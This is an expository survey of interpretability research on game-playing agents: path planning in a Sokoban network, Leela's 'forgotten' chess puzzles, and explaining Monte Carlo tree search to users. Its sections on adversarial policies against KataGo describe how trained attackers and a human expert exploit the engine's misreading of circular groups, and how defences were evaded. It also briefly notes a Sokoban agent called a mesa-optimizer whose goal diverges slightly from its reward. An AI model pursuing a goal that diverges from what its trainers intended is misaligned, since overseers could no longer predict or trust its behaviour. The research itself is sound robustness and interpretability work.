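We can follow a simplified version of this in the level above. Suppose the picture gives b2 a value of 1 for both "down" and "right". It also gives c4 a value of 1 for "right", since a push from there puts the box on the target. The wall at d2 gets −2 for "right". In each round, a route grows by one square until it meets another route, and negative values move back by one square.

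| | Down at b2 | Down at b3 | Right at b4 | Right at c4 | Right at b2 | Right at c2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the first round, the downward route from the box grows to b3, and the route from the target grows back to b4. A box that moves down from b3 arrives at b4, so the two pieces form a complete route. In the same round, c2 receives 1 from the box's route to the right and −2 from the wall, for a total of −1. In the second round, this −1 reaches b2 and cancels the 1 for "right". Only "down" is left, so the player has to go to b1 to push the box.

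This procedure rules out a push to the right by passing a negative number back from the wall. It never tries the push and finds the box stuck. In the real network, the values vary continuously, many channels are involved, and the pieces for all four boxes grow at the same time.

### Tests of the mechanism

To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what those channels had stored from earlier moves. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the plan.

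They also examined pruning in a 20-by-20 level, where a route that grew backward from the target ran into a wall. Negative values spread back along the route, and another route replaced it. When the team made the negative values near the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change prevented pruning in 85% of the cases they tested in long-term channels and 49% of those in short-term channels. The short-term figure may be lower because the competition between directions also removes arrows from those channels.

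The mechanism also explains a failure on boards much larger than those in training. Taufeeque and colleagues had previously replaced the network's output stage so that it could play on boards of any size. It solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger ones, because the values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the routes by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25, though a factor of 1.4 made the values chaotic on a larger board. Using the explanation to repair a failure in levels unlike any in training is a demanding test of it.

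Four other networks with different random starting points developed similar path channels and extension kernels, so the mechanism isn't unique to one training run.

### Why this is easier than Go

A box's route is a chain of neighbouring squares, and the network has an activation for each square, so the route can appear in the activations almost as a person would draw it. A Go move is also made at one point, but its purpose may concern a group on the other side of the board, and a drawing of the stones doesn't show that purpose.

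Sokoban also has no opponent, so a single sequence of moves is a complete plan. A plan in Go has to include responses to the different moves the opponent might make.

The targets are also visible from the start, so the agent can build a route backward from them. In Go, no point on the board marks the end of the game, and many final positions would count as a win.

The network's memory seems less important. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also probed a network that remembers nothing between moves and recomputes its whole plan each time. The probe's F1 score for box directions was 84.5%, and it still predicted about 80% of pushes 50 moves ahead. This suggests that the plan is readable largely because of the game, though both networks also preserve the layout of the board.

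### What the arrows leave out

The arrows show where each box will go, but not which box the player will move first. A probe trained in the 2024 study to find the next box to move had an F1 score of 74.2%, but changing what the probe read rarely changed which box the agent chose. Sometimes the agent pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, and the path mechanism can't explain when it switches.

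Small changes, such as moving the player by one square, can also make the network choose a different route for no apparent reason. In one level, the agent repeatedly pushes a box onto a target, removes it, and puts a second box there. Twenty-one of the 96 channels still have no clear interpretation.

The studies also differ on whether the network searches, that is, compares several plans by their expected results. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, but reported low confidence in this result. The later study found competing routes and likened their strengths to values. But a route's strength depends mainly on how it grew and which obstacles it met, so it is at best a rough estimate of how well the plan will work.

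### A plan, but a thin strategy

The arrows for the boxes are a plan, but only for one level. Knowing that a box will move down at b2 in the small level doesn't let us predict anything about the next level, where the walls and targets are in different places.

The network's way of making plans carries over. We could describe it as "connect each box to a target, prefer straight lines, drop blocked routes, and take the first route that connects". This has an aim and a method, and researchers can test predictions based on it. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route was missing two squares, the network completed both and chose the longer. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter was missing two, it chose the shorter.

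So the network has no direct preference for short routes, although its training penalised every move. It usually takes short routes because they connect sooner. The team calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They note that its goal differs slightly from the training reward. Whether the term fits depends on whether competition between routes counts as reasoning about a goal. The difference is harmless here, and the team had to plant half-finished routes to reveal it.

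This is a strategy only in a limited sense, because the game sets the aim and the aim never changes. The hardest strategic decision in Sokoban is arguably what order to move the boxes in, since one box can block another's path, and the mechanism explains that part of the agent's behaviour least. A Go player also has to choose between aims, such as saving a group or giving it up for territory elsewhere, and may have to change that choice after the opponent's next move.

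## Do the agents keep to a coherent strategy in difficult positions?

An agent with a coherent strategy has to act on the solutions it computes. If a chess program finds a forced checkmate but plays a quiet queen move instead, we can't predict its moves from the plan it computed. The agent's apparent principles also have to hold in unfamiliar positions. If a Go program keeps its groups safe in ordinary games but lets a huge one die because it has an unusual shape, the program was following a narrower rule than keeping its groups safe.

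A coherent strategy doesn't require perfect play, since people also lose games with sound strategies. But ordinary games are a weak test of coherence, because a real principle and a superficial imitation of it usually lead to the same move. Researchers have learned more from puzzles and from opponents trained to find weaknesses.

### A policy for every layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead. Only the last of its 15 layers normally produces a policy. To get one from an earlier layer, they adapted the logit lens, which researchers had used on Leela Zero. They removed everything the later layers add but kept the steps that rescale the activations.

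The layers' policies play recognisable chess. In a tournament between them, the policy read from the input alone was rated 351 Elo, the eleventh layer 1,082, the second-to-last layer 1,670 and the full network 2,268. But their preferences don't approach the final answer smoothly. In one puzzle, the early layers favour greedy captures, a middle layer favours a check and a late layer favours a quiet rook move. Only the final output favours the winning knight sacrifice.

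### Solutions that disappear

In many other puzzles, the right move ranks first at some layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the team found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves were on the board, so it can finish the winning line if the first move is played for it. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those take only two moves.

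The network's 15 layers give it 15 chances to pick the correct move. Some early layers favour captures, and 78% of the correct moves in these puzzles are captures, so a weak, greedy policy will sometimes be right for bad reasons. However, in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step. The network drops it only in the last stage of its computation, long after the greedy phase.

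The look-ahead experiments also give much the same results as on solved puzzles. Patching the target square of the third move has a large effect in the middle and late layers. Cutting the attention link that carries information from that square to the first move's target lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In one of them, the probability of the correct move falls from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe can find the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

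So information about the winning line is present and makes the winning move more likely. It is less clear that look-ahead alone had ranked the move first. The team cut the link in forgotten puzzles where patching detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. This displaced the move in 29.9% of them. In the rest, either the information had another route or something else also supported the move.

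### Is the network too cautious?

Some 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they took scores such as king safety from Stockfish 8 and calculated how much each layer's policy would change them on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

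Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $c(s)$ is the concept's score in the current position, and $c(s_m)$ is its score after the move. If a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 10, its preference for king safety is +11. The early and middle layers mostly favour moves that threaten the opponent. Later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and limit the opponent's threats.

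The team then steered the network to reduce this caution. Using positions from ordinary play, they calculated which direction in the activations increases the final policy's preference for a concept, then added or subtracted that direction. The best setting reduced the weight on limiting the opponent's threats at the second-to-last layer and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

They had chosen this setting on a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles. There it corrected 519 of the network's failures and spoiled 129 of its successes, raising the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%.

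This is good causal evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the steering does more than uncover discarded solutions. In the general set, it solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that the set contains about 450 forgotten puzzles and 690 never-solved ones, so nearly half of the 519 gains came from the never-solved group. Because puzzles reward bold moves, steering towards boldness will often produce the answer, whether or not the network had computed it.

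The team can't yet explain how the network produces its cautious play. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one.

### The network and the whole engine

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's other output, the value, rates the position after the correct move above the one after the policy's move. To make this comparison, the team had to play each move on the board and run the network again, so the value output started from a position one move further ahead than the policy did.

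Leela's policy learns to copy the visit counts of earlier searches, so the team checked whether such searches would have taught it to play cautiously in the forgotten puzzles. They ran the search from self-play on each puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network would therefore have learned to play the solutions if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. Most likely, caution works in most self-play games, and the network also plays cautiously in positions where it doesn't work.

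With enough search, the complete engine also finds the correct moves, but the final layer's mistake means it needs more simulations to find them. The selection formula for AlphaZero-type searches shows why. Suppose there are only two moves, $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$, an unvisited move has a value of 0, and the quiet move keeps returning 0.2. If the winning move has a prior of 5.8%, the search first tries it on simulation 38, whereas with a prior of 40% it would try it on simulation 3. After that first visit, a high value output for the resulting position can lead the search to visit the move again.

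"Leela ignores its own calculations" therefore applies to the policy in these puzzles, but mostly not to the engine that people play against. Despite its drawback in these puzzles, the last layer makes the network much stronger overall, and on puzzles that the network solves, it lets the engine find the answer with less search.

### How KataGo loses to a weak player

Search does not fix the problem so easily in KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker started from random play and played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As the attacker improved, the team matched it against stronger versions of KataGo, and then against versions that used more search.

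The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early when KataGo played without search. The team blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained again, and the new attacker exploited a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring, and then captures the whole ring.

This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play well above the best human level. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

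More search helps KataGo so little because its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Searching ten moves ahead doesn't help if the network also evaluates the tenth position as a certain win. The search has to reach the positions just before the capture. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, by contrast, looking one move further is usually enough to get an accurate value.

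### Why a person could copy the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several more Go programs with the same method.

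A person can learn the attack because it is a general method that doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. It works because KataGo reliably treats large rings of its own stones as safe. By the tests set out at the start, this description is one of the best readings of KataGo that anyone has, because it predicts choices in new games, it holds over many moves, and a person can apply it without running the program. Someone who took the intentional stance and expected KataGo to play as a very strong player would to win would predict these games wrongly.

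### What happens inside the network

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two boards that differ by a single stone, which breaks the ring on one of them. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. Those channels also differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on circular positions. The comparison shows where the network begins to treat intact and broken rings differently, but not that these channels cause the mistake. Patching their activations from one board to the other would test this more directly.

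*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) discusses an explanation proposed by KataGo's developer, David Wu. KataGo's network at the time consisted of layers that pass information between neighbouring points, and it may have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is alive. Suppose the network passes a running count of liberties from each stone in a chain to the next. If the chain has six liberties, the count at the far end is six. A ring has no far end, so the count can go round again and reach 12, then 18. The network would then judge the group to be very safe even while the opponent was filling its last liberties.

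Such a rule would work in nearly all self-play games, because large rings are rare. It would also explain why breaking the ring with one stone makes such a difference. But nobody has shown that the network counts this way.

### Defences and new attacks

After learning of the attack, KataGo's developers started a small share of self-play games from positions with circular groups, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker almost never won. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new network, it won 47% of its games when the network used 4,096 simulations.

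Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one of the other two, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds, and KataGo played 18% of its games in each round against the latest attacker. For the other, the team trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. This program might have avoided the weakness if it came from passing information only between neighbouring points.

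| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Games lost to a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work. The two December 2023 rows show the same attacker against different amounts of search. Otherwise each program faced a different attacker, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a worse defence. The defences did generally increase the computing needed for an attack. One attacker with less than 5% of the defender's compute beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 simulations, but in 4% at 4,096.

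Every attacker in the table uses a ring. The rings differ in size, location and the stones inside them, but people find these differences minor. Training on some rings evidently did not teach the network to recognise all of them.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and plays as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a dead group of the attacker's comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such illegal moves. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations, but it works less well than the ring attacks against deeper searches.

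### The defences since 2024

KataGo's developers announced new, stronger networks on its training page in March and April 2026. According to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, they have also released transformer networks that misread fewer complicated fights.

Neither announcement mentions circular groups. Better reading of fights might make the attack harder, but general strength has so far been a poor guide to this weakness, and the earlier transformer program also lost to circular groups. Tseng and colleagues also mention a design that mixes the two kinds of layer. It evaluated a set of circular positions more accurately than a standard network of similar size, but still not reliably. To find out whether the 2026 networks are safe, someone would have to train new attackers against them, because a network that beats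 the existing attackers may still lose to new ones.

A person has also beaten KataGo with what looks like ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo won a match against it 2–1 in July 2026, with a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game. He had studied KataGo for months, and in the deciding game he played calmly for territory. Shin thought KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind.

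If he is right, a program that plays soundly when behind may be choosing moves the same way it always does, but with an inaccurate model of its opponent. KataGo's search normally predicts the opponent's replies with its own network, so it gives a low rating to a gamble that works only if the opponent blunders, even if that gamble would be the best chance against a person.

### The missing threats in four-in-a-row

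The four-in-a-row agents that Lin and colleagues trained in 2024, which missed the forced win in 45% of puzzles, may have failed for another reason. A player forces a win by building threats one after another, and each threat begins with two pieces in a row. Probes for features that human players use found three in a row in the network, but not two in a row. An agent that doesn't represent a threat until it is nearly complete would tend to notice the opponent's threats in time to block them but overlook the start of its own.

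This fits the defensive play the team saw and the improvement after they added two-in-a-row features to the agent's outputs. It isn't proof, because a probe can miss information that a network stores in another form, and good extra features might help any small agent. These agents were also less dominant than KataGo. They averaged 90 Elo points above the best human player in the comparison, which corresponds to an expected score of about 63%.

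### Errors or habits?

On one interpretation, these agents have strategies but make errors in carrying them out, as people do. A grandmaster who misses a checkmate still has a strategy. The attacks on KataGo also give a distorted picture of its play, because the attackers were trained to find its worst positions. The copy of KataGo they played could not learn between games, whereas a professional who lost a large ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game. If a person could not learn between games either, millions of games against them would probably reveal strange weaknesses too.

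On the other interpretation, an agent has many local habits that only resemble a strategy, because training kept the habits that win ordinary games. Leela's caution seems to be such a habit in the forgotten puzzles. Its policy stays cautious even when a sacrifice forces checkmate in two, whereas a player who was cautious for a reason would make the sacrifice because it carries no risk. KataGo's treatment of rings is stronger evidence, because KataGo still failed on variants after training on many examples, while a beginner can learn to defend against rings from a short explanation.

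This second view has difficulty explaining how well the agents play. Nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, and the agents still choose excellent moves there. Habits that combine so well in new positions already achieve much of what a strategy would. The dispute is then partly about how far each habit extends and whether anything coordinates them.

Several experiments could separate the two views:

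- **Train on some rings and test on others.** If a network has one concept of a safe group and merely misapplied it, correcting it on a few kinds of ring should also fix the rest. If it has separate habits, each kind will need its own training. The results so far favour habits, but attackers look for exactly the variants that still work. A random sample of new rings would show more fairly how much the network has learned.
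- **Change something that should not matter.** Researchers could break a ring with one stone while leaving the group's liberties and its real chance of survival the same. A judgement based on safety would stay put. One based on shape would jump.
- **Vary what is at stake.** If Leela's caution serves the aim of winning, it should be strongest when Leela is ahead and weaken when only a risk can save the game. A habit would be about equally strong in both cases.
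- **Vary the opponent.** KataGo's search could use a weaker player's network to predict the replies. If KataGo then took more risks when behind, its restraint against Shin would look like part of a strategy.

For now, Leela's complete engine is better described as having a strategy and making errors, since a moderate amount of search corrects most of the policy's mistakes in these puzzles. Separate habits better explain how KataGo judges circular groups, because neither a vast search nor repeated retraining has been enough to correct it. A program can easily have both, so KataGo may pursue territory consistently for a whole game and still depend, at each step, on a rule for judging groups that fails when the stones form a ring.

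## What can designers and users be told about such an agent?

Developers need to predict an agent's failures and repair them, while players need to know why it ranks one move above another and when to rely on it. A developer who learns that KataGo misevaluates circular groups can start more of its training games from such positions. A player who reviews their own games with KataGo can't retrain it, but can stop trusting its winning probability when a large circular group appears on the board.

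### Who asks what

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik argues that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, who lacks the facts needed to explain what it does. A complete list of a network's weights doesn't help much, since engineers already have that list and are often the first to ask for a better explanation.

His example is a program that estimates whether a loan applicant is a financial risk. He sorts the people involved with it by role and matches each role to a question. The last column of the table below applies his scheme to a Go program.

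| Role | Loan program | Main question | Go program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the data | What does it do? | Person who runs the analysis for a broadcast |
| Executor | Employee who decides on the loan | Why does it do that? | Player who decides whether to adopt a move |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why does it do that? | Student whose moves the program marks as mistakes |
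| Examiner | Regulator | Why does it do that? | Tester who looks for weaknesses |
| Creator | Engineer | How does it work? | KataGo's developers |

The questions come from David Marr, who studied vision. The "what" question is which outputs go with which inputs. The "why" question is which regularity in the world the outputs follow, such as a link between low income and missed payments. The "how" question is which steps lead from input to output, and the "where" question is which physical parts carry out those steps. If a network avoids a broken ladder, "that white stone breaks the ladder" answers the "why" question. The signal in channel 118 of Leela Zero's network is part of the answer to the "how" question.

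We can therefore often explain why the agent chose a move by looking at the board instead of the network. But this only works if the network follows the regularity we think it does. Zednik mentions the story, probably invented, of a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather in the photographs. KataGo's handling of rings is a real example. The explanation "it left the group alone because the group was safe" works in ordinary games but fails when the group forms a ring.

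### When aims and beliefs are enough

An explanation can also leave out the network's workings and refer only to beliefs and desires attributed to the system, as in Dennett's intentional stance. Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that this is often enough for someone judging whether a decision was justified. The explanation has to be short enough to understand and predict what the system will do with new inputs much better than chance, but it doesn't have to match the network's internal computation.

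Zerilli's main argument compares machines with people who do the same job. A town council can justify a ban on tall buildings by saying that it wants to preserve the local parks and believes the ban will protect them. Nobody demands scans of the councillors' brains, although brains are at least as hard to understand as neural networks. Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more of a machine that takes over such a decision. He gives the example of a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. The explanation "It believes that snow means wolf" leaves out every layer and weight, but anyone can see from it that the classification was unjustified.

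Zerilli also uses Dennett's example of a chess computer. Suppose it moved its knight because, after weighing the risks and gains, it ranked that move above all the others. According to Zerilli, someone who knows what good chess looks like can judge the move from this explanation. This example is less convincing, because the same kind of explanation would fit almost any move the computer plays. A judge who plays worse than the computer also can't easily tell whether the ranking was right.

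Zerilli names several cases in which people need more:

- The explanation in terms of aims and beliefs may not predict the system's behaviour reliably.
- People may know the system's reason but be unable to evaluate it. One medical system, for example, linked asthma to recovery from pneumonia. The likely cause is that patients with asthma get more aggressive treatment, but other surprising correlations have no known explanation.
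- A very simple system may hardly make decisions at all, and we should then expect a fuller account of how it works.
- Anyone who wants to repair, control or improve a system has to know how it works.

The second case is unusual for a loan program but common for a superhuman Go program, because even professionals often can't evaluate the reasons for its moves. The last case covers most of what designers want. "It wants to win and believes that large rings are safe" meets both of Zerilli's conditions. A player needs little else to beat KataGo, but a developer can't use that description to fix the network.

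Zerilli limits his argument to networks that learned from labelled examples, such as those that assign risk scores to prisoners. The argument fits self-play agents better in one respect. He concedes that a risk-scoring network's aims are rather trivial, whereas a chess program pursues a goal against resistance.

### How designers can use a tree

Designers can find faults in an agent without understanding its whole strategy. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) looked for such faults in an agent that plays Tug of War, a game they made with the engine of the video game StarCraft 2. Every 30 seconds, each player buys buildings in one of two lanes. The buildings produce units, which automatically march down the lane and attack the enemy's base.

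The agent resembles AlphaZero, but it searches with a learned model of the game, as MuZero does. The positions in its tree consist of facts a person can read, such as the health of each base and the number of units in each part of a lane, unlike MuZero's hidden states. It looks two decisions ahead, considering 20 of its own actions and 10 of the opponent's at the first decision, then 5 and 3 at the second, which makes 3,000 final positions. A person can compare a single step with the rules, but nobody could follow all 3,000 positions.

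Three of the system's developers and two of its designers studied the trees together for about four hours. They chose 13 games that the agent had lost and focused on moments just before its winning probability dropped suddenly and moments when the probability varied widely between actions. The openings were of little use, because nearly all actions there had the same rating.

In one tree, the model predicted that a badly damaged base would regain health, which the rules don't allow. In another, purchases in the top lane changed the number of units in the bottom lane. In a third, the opponent had units that none of its buildings could have produced. Designers could address the first error with more training on badly damaged bases, which had become rare in self-play because the agent usually won.

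This is good evidence that people can find real faults one step at a time. But these five had built the system, and an outsider might do much worse. The method is also less suited to AlphaGo Zero, which can't make errors of this kind because it computes positions from the actual rules. Its faults lie mostly in the network's policy and values, and the rules of Go don't determine what those should be.

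### Turning a search into words

Most users don't want to read a search tree. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that answers questions from dispatchers at a transport service whose passengers book individual trips. A program assigns each new passenger to a vehicle, using Monte Carlo tree search to simulate how later requests might turn out. Dispatchers can ask whether the passenger will arrive on time, why the program didn't choose another vehicle, or what would happen with a vehicle that the search hardly considered. To answer the last kind of question, the tool first runs more simulations.

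The dispatcher fills in a question template, and the tool translates it into computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures. "Will the passenger arrive on time?" becomes

$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \leq t_d + t_a)$$

Here $t_{\text{est}}$ is the estimated arrival time, $t_d$ the requested time and $t_a$ the delay the service allows. $A$ means "on every branch" and $G$ means "at every point along it". The tool checks this condition throughout the tree, records each violation and puts the results into an answer template.

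In a sample answer, the program has simulated about 150 possible futures. The passenger is late in about 10% of them, and the delay averages 23 minutes. These numbers come from the search tree, but a dispatcher could easily misread them. The 23 minutes is an average over the late cases only. If the passenger is on time in the other 90%, the average delay over all cases is about 2.3 minutes. The 10% also differs somewhat from the passenger's risk of being late, because the search spends most of its simulations on plans that look good.

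An and colleagues asked 82 participants to compare these answers with a map of the vehicles and with a picture of the search tree. In each of five scenarios, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they understood the explanation, found it satisfying, thought it complete, and could use it to judge how reliable the program was. The written answers had the highest average on all four questions in every scenario, and their lead was larger among people who knew nothing about the search algorithm. The study measured satisfaction and how well people felt they understood, but it did not test whether they could predict the program's next assignment or notice a wrong explanation.

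A later version lets users ask questions in their own words. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, use a language model to sort each question into one of 26 types and write the answer, while logic still supplies the evidence from the search tree. They compared the answers to 620 questions with reference answers they had written by hand. On an automatic measure of factual consistency, the open model Llama 3.1 scored 26% by itself and 68% with the logic, and OpenAI's GPT models rose from 42% to 72%. This comparison is closer to a test of faithfulness, but even with the logic, more than a quarter of the first answers failed.

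With both tools, someone has to define what matters in the application, such as lateness or vehicle capacity. Kowalski and colleagues avoid this by using statistics that common extensions of the search collect in any game. Their agent runs in Ludii, a system with over 1,400 games. One statistic is a move's average result wherever it occurs in the simulations, and another is its average result as a reply to a particular move.

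These statistics can show whether a move is good in general or only in the current situation. In one Breakthrough position, the agent's chosen move scores 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. The move averages only 0.28 across all simulated positions, but 0.72 as a reply to the opponent's last move. A program can report this difference without any built-in knowledge of Breakthrough, and a learner could use it.

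Another of their examples shows how easily such text can overstate the evidence. In a Gomoku position with 221 possible moves, the explanation describes 89 moves as having a decisive advantage and 84 as having a decisive disadvantage, and says that 95 moves have a higher winning probability than the one the agent chose. But the agent ran only 4,671 simulations and spent 1,111 of them on its chosen move, which leaves an average of about 16 for each of the others. Many of the extreme ratings probably rest on only a handful of simulations each. Kowalski and colleagues present these explanations as a proof of concept and have not yet tested them on users.

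*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* relies most heavily on a language model. The model identifies which position and action a question is about. The system then separately checks whether the recorded tree contains enough evidence, and runs more simulations from that position if it doesn't. The language model then writes an answer from the recorded numbers. This approach could handle Baier and Kaisers's example of a student who asks about a capture that the search never examined.

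The test involved no users and was run on FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. On 21 prepared questions, the language model identified the right position 20 times and the right action 15 times. The check for missing evidence was right every time, but it used fixed rules and some help from a person. Fifteen of the 21 answers mentioned all the evidence the researchers looked for.

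The paper prints one answer, which explains why the agent moved left. The answer puts the risk of moving left at 58.4%, but it gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. If 34.1% were right, moving down would have been safer, yet the answer uses that figure as a reason against moving down. It also leaves out the fourth direction. A check that only looks for a mention of the chosen action and the risks would miss these problems.

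### One move, explained to three people

In the earlier position where Black blocks White's weak group, the search gave 960 of its 1,600 simulations to the block, which it rated at a 60% chance of winning. It gave 300 to a push along the side (60.5%) and 20 to capturing two stones (42%). Suppose we also repeat the search ten times, and the block comes out first in seven runs and the push in three.

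The player wants to know why the program didn't capture, and the engineer is looking for faults. The operator runs the program for a broadcast and has to decide how to present its choice.

| Told to | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Player | "After the block, the program expects White to run along the side." | Tree: 576 of the 960 simulations |
| Player | "Capturing the two stones looked much worse." | Tree, but only 20 simulations |
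| Player | "Black blocks in order to build a wall facing the centre." | Interpretation |
| Operator | "The block and the push are about equally good for the program." | Tree and repeated searches |
| Operator | "Black would win 60% of games from here." | Interpretation, until someone compares such estimates with results |
| Engineer | "The push had a prior of only 5% but ended with a slightly higher value than the block." | Tree |
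| Engineer | "The network underrates pushes along the side." | Interpretation, based on one position |

The interpretations may be the most useful statements in the table, and we can test them. To test the one about the wall, we could look for similar positions where White already controls the centre, so a wall would be worthless. If the program blocks just as often there, the wall is probably not the reason. The engineer could collect a few hundred positions with a push along the side, search each for much longer, and count how often the push ends up as the best move despite a low prior.

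The statements also differ in how long they stay useful. The player's first statement may be out of date after White's reply. The engineer's last statement, if true, predicts mistakes in many future games. An interface could show this difference by marking which sentences come from the current search and which come from tests over many positions.

### Agents built to be readable

Designers can also build the agent so that part of it is readable from the start. For example, the Tug of War agent has readable positions. An agent that uses options could show its current subgoal, such as "enclosing the group on the right".

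Requiring an agent to follow labelled subgoals may weaken its play. Suppose an enclosure takes six moves and White starts a bigger fight elsewhere after the second move. If the agent has to finish the enclosure, it loses the fight. If it can drop a subgoal whenever something better comes up, it plays as flexibly as AlphaGo Zero, but the label on the screen becomes a less reliable guide to its next moves. The label can also be wrong, because a designer may name an option "enclose" while training teaches it to do something else that wins more games.

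A policy written as a program avoids some of these problems, because the code that people read is the code that chooses the move. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) modified a method that builds up a collection of policies, each trained to do well against the existing ones. Reinforcement learning normally produces each new policy as a neural network, but they have a language model write it as readable code. They report a varied set of explainable policies that perform competitively with the baselines.

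If that holds up, readability doesn't always require giving up much performance. But it is weak evidence about chess or Go, where the strongest programs rely on learned judgements that are hard to write down as rules. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) lists other work in which language models write policies as programs, with tasks that include robot control, navigation, grid worlds and repeated social dilemmas, but no board games. Recent measurements of how much explicit subgoals reduce a strong game-playing agent's performance are even harder to find.

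Smaller steps towards readability can take little effort, like the decoder that Guei and colleagues added to MuZero. It made the positions readable, but did not make the agents' aims any easier to read.

A strategy can also be hard to identify in readable code. A program may run to thousands of lines, or call a neural network to evaluate whether a group is safe. A language model may give a variable a misleading name. A reader who thinks a line makes the agent defend its weak groups can test this by deleting the line and seeing whether the agent stops defending them.

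### Fluent explanations and misplaced trust

If people judge an explanation by how clear and complete it sounds, better writing will make any agent seem more trustworthy. This is a serious objection to tools that describe an agent's search in words, because the easiest way to evaluate these tools is to ask users for ratings.

In *Explainable Search: An Exploratory Study in SameGame*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) found some evidence for it. In SameGame, the player clears a board of coloured blocks by removing same-coloured groups. The team generated nine types of explanation for moves chosen by Monte Carlo tree search. Some used the search's statistics, some described the board (for example, the size of the largest group) and some did both. The team also wrote one deceptive explanation by hand, which supported the recommended move with reasons against it and rejected another move with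 reasons in its favour. The 22 respondents rated all the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Understandable | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Search statistics only | 3.48 | 2.47 |
| Description of the board only | 4.06 | 3.79 |
| Both | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| Deceptive | 3.55 | 3.45 |

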